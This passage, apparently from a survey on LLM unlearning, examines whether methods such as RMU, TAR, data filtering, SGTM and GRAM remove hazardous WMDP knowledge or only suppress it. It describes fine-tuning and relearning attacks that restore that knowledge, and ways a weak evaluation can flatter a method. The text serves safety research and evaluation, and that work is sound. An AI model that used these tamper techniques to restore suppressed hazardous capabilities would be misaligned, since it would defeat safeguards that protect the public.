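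The results for the birthdays were different. The people were invented, so Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on their birthdays. Retraining again recovered most of what RMU had hidden, but the recovery ratios for gradient difference and RIA were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a ratio of about 25%, so these two methods came fairly close to removing the information on this test.

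They suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallower traces than original training does, and that unlearning can reverse them more easily. They had only one dataset of this kind, but this is still a good reason not to assume that success on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, will carry over to WMDP.

They also used birthdays to check that RTT can find knowledge when it is definitely there. They trained a model on the birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the unlearning couldn't change the weights that had learned the facts. They also had the model keep other birthdays from the same source, which forced it to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. By the formula above,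 R is about 76%.

That is encouraging, because hiding facts selectively should be harder to undo than hiding a whole subject. But a negative result wouldn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because restoring one fact then wouldn't restore the others. The test also can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, which isn't made up of independent facts.

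### What can leak between facts

RTT is convincing only if learning T doesn't help with V. Running the same retraining on a model that never learned either set tests this directly. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, using Llama 3 before it was trained on them, and their highest accuracy on V was 31.2%. Some of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing is probably luck, because they took the best result from several learning rates and training lengths. They had no such model for WMDP-Deduped, so the evidence that T and V are independent there comes from the filter and their own reading of the questions.

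Duplicates are the obvious risk, and they can be easy to miss. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different birth years, and with that version retraining recovered the forgotten information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them. Most of the recovery after gradient difference and RIA then disappeared, which reversed the verdict on both methods.

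Facts can also overlap without being duplicates. For example, the kite makers' overtime in February suggests a festival in March. A program that looks for similar wording may miss this, and in technical subjects it takes an expert to notice that one answer follows from another.

The answer options are another source of leakage between T and V. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model could learn this habit from T, apply it to V, and gain about 20 points without recovering any hazardous facts. The filter for WMDP-Deduped removes similar questions but not this kind of cue, so an evaluator should also test the retrained model on the options alone or on WMDP-Bio Robust.

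Retraining may also simply repair a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%. Retraining raised its score on the hazardous questions by 16.5 points, but also its general accuracy to 54.5%. Reporting MMLU before and after retraining makes such cases easy to spot.

### Loosely related public text

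An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on harmless text about a related subject would be enough to bring those facts back. For WMDP, they trained on general passages based on public articles and made sure that none directly answered a test question. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers from 1 to 10.

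The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning on the harmless passages. A separate experiment on Zephyr-7B used small adapters for the unlearning instead of changing all the weights. The original model's grade was 5.92, and relearning raised the grade of the model unlearned with NPO from 1 to 5.08, an R of 83%.

A higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge has returned, because a model that goes from gibberish to fluent sentences will get a better grade even if its facts are wrong. But Hu and colleagues also tested models with multiple-choice questions, using gradient ascent as the unlearning method, and saw the same recovery.

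| Relearning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.67% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| General text on related subjects, in German | 43.76% |
| General text on related subjects, in English | 47.79% |

Retraining on gibberish left the score at chance, so retraining alone doesn't explain the recovery. German text raised the score nearly as much as English text did, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the wording of the questions.

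Hu and colleagues checked whether relearning text itself teaches the answers by using it to fine-tune models that had never learned the material. In TOFU, for example, they retrained an unlearned model on questions that mentioned only one book by each invented author, and it could then name some of the authors' other books. A model that had seen only the relearning text could name none. They ran this check on TOFU, Harry Potter and an artificial set of names, but not on WMDP. General biology text could give some indirect help with WMDP's questions, so the objection that it teaches the answers still applies there, though less strongly.

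The experiment with artificial names suggests how the recovery works. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise strings of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They unlearned the strings and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model began producing "Mark" again too, although the retraining text never included it. Unlearning had made each name less likely at its position in the string but had left the link between the two names. Similarly, a model that starts writing about Velmora's festival again may go on to write "March".

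Whether the pair returned depended heavily on how often it had appeared. With seven appearances, it returned in 8% of outputs after 7 steps and in all of them after 17. With only one, it never returned. A relearning test may therefore be good at finding facts that were repeated many times in the training data but poor at finding those that appeared only once. This gap is worrying for hazardous knowledge, since the rarest details may matter most.

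Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to how closely the relearning text relates to the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds instead that a shared topic plays a limited role and that shared sentence structure matters more. The gibberish comparison can't settle the disagreement, because gibberish shares neither the topic nor the structure. Until it is settled, a careful tester would vary both, since a test that uses only encyclopedia articles might miss knowledge that question-and-answer text on the same subject would bring back.

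### Repeats in 2026

Researchers have since repeated these tests on newer models, mostly with the same result. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested methods related to RMU that steer activations towards random directions or directions linked to truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. Whichever direction the method used, the forgotten knowledge came back fully after fine-tuning on a few forgotten or related samples.

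*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* covers four models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B, models unlearned with the methods that looked best before retraining recovered the most after it. Che and colleagues had seen the same with RR and ELM. This makes sense if those methods look good because they change so little. A method that hides one subject and leaves the rest of the model working also leaves retraining very little to repair. By contrast, the Llama-3.1-8B models that unlearning had wrecked recovered at most 1.2 points.

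*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies RTT to WMDP-Deduped, with some further filtering. On cybersecurity, retraining raised a variant of RMU from 28.0% to 50.5%, against 57.6% for the original model (R = 76%). On biology, it raised a newer combination of techniques only from 22.8% to 26.4%, against 64.0% for the original model (R of about 9%). That combination scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% before unlearning, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. This is the best WMDP result in any of these studies, but it comes from one form of retraining, and other methods have looked just as good until someone tried harder to recover the knowledge.

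### How a weak test flatters a method

A developer who wants a low R can get one by testing badly. Deeb and Roger express the proper goal as

$$U^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The best unlearning method leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the strongest attack that uses only T. No tester can try every attack, so any R measured in an experiment is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

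With too few retraining steps, the model doesn't have time to recover, and with too many it starts to overfit, repeating its new training data instead of using what it learned earlier. On one TOFU model, Hu and colleagues recovered the missing book titles in 40% of cases after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. In their Harry Potter experiment, a model correctly answered a question with "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps but answered "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. Someone who had tested only the final model would have concluded that the name was gone. Evaluators should therefore measure the score at several points and report the highest.

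The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value differs between unlearned models. Deeb and Roger tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. They searched a much wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual and reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Che and colleagues tried nine fine-tuning attacks on TAR. Only one raised its score much, so a tester who picked one attack at random would have had an 89% chance of missing it.

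Using the same retraining settings for every unlearning method can favour a method that happens to do well under those settings. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) takes the better approach of tuning the attack separately for each unlearned model. It also reports results for harmful and harmless retraining data separately. This separation is useful because harmless data is very unlikely to have taught the model any hazardous knowledge that returns, and because an honest customer could bring that knowledge back by accident when retraining on such data.

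As with prompts and probes, keeping the best of many attempts inflates the result. If a model is guessing on 157 questions, the best of 36 independent scores would typically be about 32%. Luck could explain a rise to 30%, but not to 50% or 60%. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on one group of questions and reporting the score on another.

The choice of questions can affect the conclusion more than any of these settings. Hu and colleagues retrained a version of Zephyr-7B that had been unlearned with RMU, then scored it on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. They tried a second attack that used knowledge of which layer RMU had altered.

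| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice | R | Written answers (1–10) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | – | 5.92 | – |
| After RMU | 30.9% | – | 1.89 | – |
| Ordinary relearning | 48.1% | 83% | 2.24 | 9% |
| Relearning aimed at the altered layer | 40.3% | 45% | 4.84 | 73% |

After ordinary relearning, the same model had recovered 83% of its loss on multiple-choice questions but 9% on written answers, where it mostly repeated a single token. Reporting only the written answers would have made the method look robust, and the second attack shows that it wasn't. A claim of removal should be judged by the highest R on any sound measure, because a model that can still use knowledge to choose the right answer hasn't lost it. The written answers are more informative about what an attacker would gain.

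Some researchers report how long recovery takes instead of a single final score. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model unlearned with its method needed 820 steps to regain 90% of the original performance, while one unlearned with a version of NPO needed 290. A tester who stopped at 500 steps might have passed the first model and failed the second, although both eventually recover. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without a reliable baseline, so the count alone doesn't show whether 820 steps is a lot. The natural baseline is a control model that was never trained on the hazardous knowledge.

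## Comparing with models that never saw the material

An evaluator can separate recovered knowledge from new learning in a relearning test by giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that was never trained on the hazardous material. In the invented relearning test described earlier, an RMU model's biology score rose from 31.2% to 58%, a gain of about 27 points. Suppose a comparable model, trained without any hazardous biology, rises from 30% to 40% on the same texts. It had nothing to recover, so it must have gained those 10 points by learning new material or getting better at the test. The unlearned model could have gained about 10 of its 27 points in the same way.

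The recovery fraction can take this into account by subtracting the control's gain, where *c* stands for the control's scores:

$$R_{\text{adj}}=\frac{(s_{\text{relearned}}-s_{\text{unlearned}})-(c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}})}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}=\frac{26.8-10}{32.5}\approx 0.52$$

The recovery fraction falls from 82% to 52%. With 1,273 questions, adding two scores to the formula raises the fraction's standard error from about 5.5 to about 8 percentage points.

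Subtracting all 10 points may be too generous to the developer. Suppose the fine-tuning texts mention the month of Velmora's kite festival. The control learns "March" from them, but an unlearned model that still held the fact could have answered correctly without them. The adjusted figure may therefore understate what the unlearned model retained, so an evaluator should report it next to the unadjusted one.

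Both figures also depend on when the tester stops. Measuring how much text each model needs to reach the same score is often more informative. In the earlier example, one model relearned Velmora from three articles, while a model never trained on it needed 180. This comparison follows directly from the definition of removal, but it requires a control that matches the unlearned model in size, design and other training data. Few such controls exist, because someone has to train the language model a second time without the material.

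### Training a language model on filtered text

The main experiment of this kind on WMDP's subject matter is *Deep Ignorance*, first published in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text, varying only how much hazardous biology they filtered out.

The filter's first stage used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program searched every training document for these terms, and the documents that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents read the rest and discarded those it rated as hazardous. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

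Training also had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and instructions. For the "strong" filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document in both phases. For the "weak" filter, they did the same in the first phase, but in the second they kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless.

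| Model | Documents removed, first / second phase | Robust biology questions | Cloze biology questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% / 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The robust and cloze versions of WMDP limit guessing from the answer options. On the cloze version, both filtered models scored within the range expected from guessing, which has a standard error of 1.3 points for 1,076 questions. Both scored well above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, as they did on the full biology set. Scores on the robust questions differ by less than a point between the paper's tables.

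Filtering hardly reduced general ability, measured as the average of four standard tests. The weak filter appears to have improved the average, mostly because of a gain on one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. The MMLU score was 44.92% without filtering, 43.21% with the strong filter and 44.82% with the weak one.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then compared filtering with unlearning applied after training. They used circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions, on the unfiltered model, and also tried a version strengthened with adversarial training. Before any attack, the results were close. Circuit breaking gave somewhat lower multiple-choice scores, and filtering gave lower cloze scores.

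Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning. The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from the articles, so the circuit-broken model is very unlikely to have learned it from them either. The knowledge that returned must already have been in its weights. Without the filtered models, the recovery could have been attributed to useful biology in the articles.

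Another test was to fine-tune the models on the hazardous material itself, going through the biology forget texts twice. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Most earlier relearning tests were far smaller; Che and colleagues, for example, used at most 16 steps.

The choice of fine-tuning text affects how much a control learns, as it does for an unlearned model. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues used the same number of tokens but fine-tuned on the 80,000 documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. The filtered model learned less from these than from the forget papers. Subtracting the control's gain from the unlearned model's may therefore give the wrong result if the two models were fine-tuned on different collections.

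The filtered models also exposed a weakness in tests that disturb a model's activations. O'Brien and colleagues optimised disturbances so that a model answered 32 practice questions correctly, then applied them to the remaining questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the disturbances made the models better at picking likely options. If an unlearned model's score rises under such an attack, an evaluator should check how much a filtered model gains before attributing the rise to recovered knowledge.

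### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

A model trained on filtered data can still read an answer from a passage it is given. This limits what filtering can protect against, especially now that many models can search the web. It doesn't show that the filter missed anything, since reading an answer from a passage takes no prior knowledge of the subject.

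Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts. This is an advantage for a company worried about search tools, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. But it is evidence against removal, because a model that merely lacked knowledge of a hazardous subject could still read about it, which a circuit-broken model apparently can't do. An evaluator could check any unlearning method quickly this way. If a model can't find the month of the festival in an article that states it, unlearning has damaged or blocked its ability to handle the subject, and its low score without the article doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

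None of the combinations held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then also supplied the abstracts.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets were the same size.

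Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a stated error of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction, measured from chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 0.33$$

By the same measure, the filtered model kept two-thirds of what the unfiltered model knew or could guess from the options, so it would make a poor never-trained control. The unfiltered model also scored low, which left little room for filtering to lower the score. At the chosen setting, filtering did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. However, Chen and colleagues tried many filter thresholds, and the one they highlight may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

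Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, using artificial examples written by a language model. A large model given written instructions did best, but running it over all the training data would have taken too much compute. They therefore scanned the data with a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, and tried having the large model review whatever the small one flagged. This two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the large model had done well. A filter can therefore do well in its own test and still fail in training, so a developer who claims that a model never saw the material should also show what the model knows.

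They left fine-tuning for future work, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly their filtered model would learn what it lacked.

### Filtering protein models

Training control models takes less compute when the models are smaller and more specialised. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in such strings. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. At every size, they trained one model on unfiltered data and several on filtered data. Their broadest filter removed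 all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect also grew with model size. In one test, models ranked mutations by how strongly they affect a protein, and the researchers scored how well the rankings agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered models gained as much as the unfiltered ones.

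The average hides how much the effect differed between virus families. One family accounted for about 78% of the loss in the largest model's ability to fill in viral proteins. For most of the others, the researchers couldn't be confident that the ranking of mutations had got worse. An evaluator who uses a filtered model as a control should check that the filter worked on each topic, for the same reason that WMDP scores should be reported by topic.

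Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought the filtered models back to the level of unfiltered models of the same size, or very close to it, and slightly worsened their performance on other proteins. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took $47 to $79 of computing time. It needed at least three times as much computation as the same recovery at 650 million parameters, so Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

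*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study measure the durability of filtering against different things, so they seem to disagree about it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes filtering a language model's data as over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. Maiwald and colleagues accept that comparison, but estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would still cost less than $100 in computing time. Filtering can therefore be much more durable than those other defences and still be cheap to reverse. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to about 0.06% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model.

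The low cost of reversing the filter also limits what unlearning can achieve. Even if a developer truly removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model of this size, an attacker with the right texts could restore it for less than $100.

Finding those texts may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even WMDP was expensive to produce, and that dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a proxy for it. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable collection. This is reasonable for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

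### How far the protein results carry over

Maiwald and colleagues didn't use WMDP, which tests knowledge of facts. They measured a protein model's skill at predicting sequences, which varies by degree. Part of that skill carries over from other living things to viruses, so a protein model can learn something about viral proteins from bacterial ones. A language model, by contrast, can't work out the month of Velmora's festival from text about festivals elsewhere.

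Another of their experiments shows how this can inflate a recovery fraction. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The fine-tuning had improved a general skill, so the 63% does not show that the filtered model still contained knowledge of viruses. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same measurements, and the filtered model remained 0.091 behind it. The original gap was about 0.116, so fine-tuning both models closed about a fifth of it.

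O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which suggests that general improvement is less likely to bring back answers to WMDP questions. The warning still applies to broader skills such as programming, and possibly to WMDP when the fine-tuning texts cover general biology.

Viral proteins are also easier to label than hazardous text. A program can identify them with few mistakes because public databases record which organism a protein comes from, whereas no database records which web pages contain hazardous biology. The protein models are therefore unusually clean controls, and text filters will probably let more hazardous material through.

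The findings from protein models most likely to carry over are that filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities and that retraining on the removed material used only a small fraction of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* found the same. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a larger fraction of their original training tokens to recover, but they report that an earlier study of GPT-2 language models by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found otherwise. Maiwald and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

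Other studies of biological models also found that filtering is vulnerable to fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that, in some cases, fine-tuning could quickly recover knowledge that filtering had excluded. Maiwald and colleagues also describe an experiment on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out the viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning improved some of its abilities with those viruses. Calculating what share of the loss was recovered requires a comparison with a model trained on the excluded material as well as one that never saw it. That share is unknown for Evo 2 because nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

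### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer who filters data has to decide what to remove before training, and gets a single model with fixed knowledge. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative called gradient routing. The developer trains on all the data but makes the model store hazardous knowledge in a chosen part of its weights, and later deletes that part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in a project involving Anthropic. They set aside some of the model's weights in every layer as "forget" weights and treat the rest as "retain" weights. A classifier then sorts the training texts into three groups, and the training program handles each group differently:

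| Training text | Weights used to predict the next word | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Forget weights only |
| Labelled harmless | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose the developer wants to confine knowledge of Velmora to the forget weights. When the model trains on a labelled article about the kite festival, the program works out how every weight should change to make the festival's month, "March", more likely, but it changes only the forget weights. When the model trains on a harmless text, it runs without the forget weights, which prepares it for their removal. After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero.

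The earlier version of gradient routing blocks the learning signal at the activations in some layers. This distorts the signal for the other weights and still lets some hazardous text change weights outside the chosen part. SGTM avoids both problems by computing the full signal and then discarding part of it.

SGTM's main appeal is how it handles hazardous texts that the classifier misses. With filtering, these texts stay in the data and the whole model learns from them. With SGTM, they can still change all the weights, but most of the change happens in the forget weights, because those already respond to the subject. The researchers call this absorption, and they tested it by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did, though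 the model's English was somewhat worse.

For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

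Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the model with the lighter filter needed 85 million. The RMU model therefore relearned biology with about a seventh of the tokens needed by a strictly filtered model that had read very little of it. If removal means that relearning takes as much training as learning the first time, this is the most direct measurement of it among these studies. However, the result comes from one small model, general rather than hazardous biology, and a test of word prediction instead of WMDP questions. They also designed SGTM themselves, and a developer with more interest in RMU might have found better settings for it.

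### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, working at the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). Their method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general weights to make predictions, but most of the learning happens in the virology module. Deleting that module should remove the model's knowledge of virology, while a trusted laboratory can use the model with the module in place.

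To compare GRAM with filtering, Roland and colleagues first used short children's stories on 48 topics, four of which they treated as sensitive. They trained five ordinary models from scratch, one with all four sensitive topics filtered out and four with all but one filtered out. They then trained a single GRAM model and switched its modules on and off to imitate each of the five. It performed almost identically to the filtered models.

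They repeated the comparison with an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module removed a subject nearly as effectively as never training on it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the sensitive material, the GRAM model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models. A model that was trained normally and then treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of a model trained on everything. They concluded that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered models make this conclusion much stronger, because the same fine-tuning wasn't enough to teach them the subjects from scratch.

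A small adapter added to a filtered model did about as well as GRAM in these tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. With half the labels missing, it also removed knowledge better than filtering did. But the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as transcripts or exam questions.

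GRAM continued to match filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability by how much of its training an ordinary model of the same size would need to reach the same level. On this measure, larger models lose more when a module is deleted. In absolute terms, they are still better at the deleted subject than smaller models, presumably because they can infer more from the rest of their training data. A control therefore has to be the same size as the model under test.

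Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production models and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

GRAM could also help people test unlearning. A GRAM model with its virology module can serve as the original, and the same model without the module approximates one that was never trained on virology. Both versions come from a single training run, so an evaluator could apply an unlearning method to the full version and compare the result with the reduced one. The comparison would be only as reliable as the separation between the modules, which the evaluator would have to check against at least one filtered model.

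### Imperfect labels and missing controls

A model trained on filtered data is also an imperfect control if the filter misses hazardous documents or removes harmless ones. On a test that included ordinary web documents, the list of terms O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Most of the test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the filter may miss more hazardous material in other kinds of web text.

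Filtering too little and filtering too much bias the comparison in opposite directions. Suppose a filter lets some articles about Velmora through, so that the control needs only 90 further articles to learn the subject instead of 180. An unlearned model that needs 85 will seem to have forgotten almost everything, although it kept about half of its knowledge. If the filter instead removes too much, such as every article about festivals, the control may learn about Velmora slowly because it has learned so little about festivals in general, and an unlearned model will seem to have kept more than it did. Using two controls helps, one with a strict filter and one with a lighter one, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

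The larger obstacle is that developers have to filter the data before training. If experts later decide that another subject is dangerous, a developer who relied on filtering has to train again, while one who uses unlearning can start from the existing model. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on computing for their training runs, each of which used 128 high-end processors for about five days. Their models are small by current standards, and they stopped training when the unfiltered one could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions. A company is unlikely to retrain its largest model just to check whether unlearning worked.

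Most published unlearning results on WMDP concern models such as Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, which have no matched version trained without the hazardous texts. Using a different model as the control is risky, because it may learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. Relearning tests on held-out facts are the best substitute. They need no control as long as the facts are independent of one another, but they can't measure how much easier relearning is than learning for the first time.

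A developer can also test the method on matched models trained by others, such as the unfiltered and filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released for this kind of research. The developer would apply the unlearning method to the unfiltered model, fine-tune the unlearned model and a filtered model on the same texts, and compare how quickly each improves. If the unlearned model improves far sooner, the method suppressed the knowledge in that model, and the developer would need strong evidence to claim that it removes knowledge from other models. If the two improve at similar rates, the result is less conclusive, because Yu and colleagues found that the same method can have different effects on models with different training histories.

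## Methods built to survive retraining

Brief retraining undoes RMU, NPO and ELM, but none of these methods trains the model to resist it. Some researchers therefore see suppressing knowledge without removing it as a fault of the early methods, not of unlearning itself. Unlearning may survive retraining if developers train for durability.

The models trained on filtered data somewhat support this view, since they resist retraining without losing general ability. It is less clear whether unlearning can produce such a model from one that already has the knowledge.

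### Rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) includes retraining attacks in the unlearning process. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages. The first stage resembles RMU but works in every layer and gives each token its own random direction.

The second stage repeats the following steps 750 times:

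1. The program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how the attacked model handles another batch of hazardous text.
3. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same update, it holds the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

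Written as a formula, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a rehearsed attack, and the two λs set how much resistance and general ability count. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects attack(θ) would take too much computation, because the change must be traced through every step of the attack. The program therefore computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

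The choice of the resistance loss, L<sub>TR</sub>, mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with entropy than with the more obvious choice of rewarding high error on hazardous text after the attack. When they rewarded high error, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. After 64 steps of training on articles about Velmora, a model with maximum entropy would still assign "March" no more probability than any other token.

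They then attacked the finished model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, each run for 500 steps by default and repeated three times. The table gives the biology results in percent. The MMLU scores leave out subjects close to the hazardous material.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology | Average after attacks | R | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 70.5 | – | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% | 65.8 |
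| First stage of TAR only | 27.3 | 61.6 | 79% | 59.7 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% | 54.7 |

The rehearsals made a difference, since the first stage alone resisted the attacks little better than RMU. After the attacks, TAR's accuracy also stayed near chance in chemistry (27.1%) and cybersecurity (28.6%). TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects.

However, Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when a TAR model's hazardous score stays low after an attack, its score on harmless subjects is low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is then the attacker's problem. This is a fair argument about risk, since an attacker with a broken model has gained little, but it is much weaker as an argument that the knowledge was removed, since the low score may only reflect the damage. In another experiment, they skipped the first stage, and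 the attacks lowered the biology score on average, from 47.3% to 35.5%.

### What happened when others tested TAR

In the first version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that the method resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and most of 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the threat TAR was built to resist.

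Qi and colleagues first reran three of the original attacks, of 1,000 steps each, with the original code. The TAR paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training texts, among other things. The published results fell within the range they saw, but the highest-scoring run of every attack exceeded 60%, a recovery fraction of at least 75% based on the scores in the table.

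An attacker can keep the best of several runs. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success.

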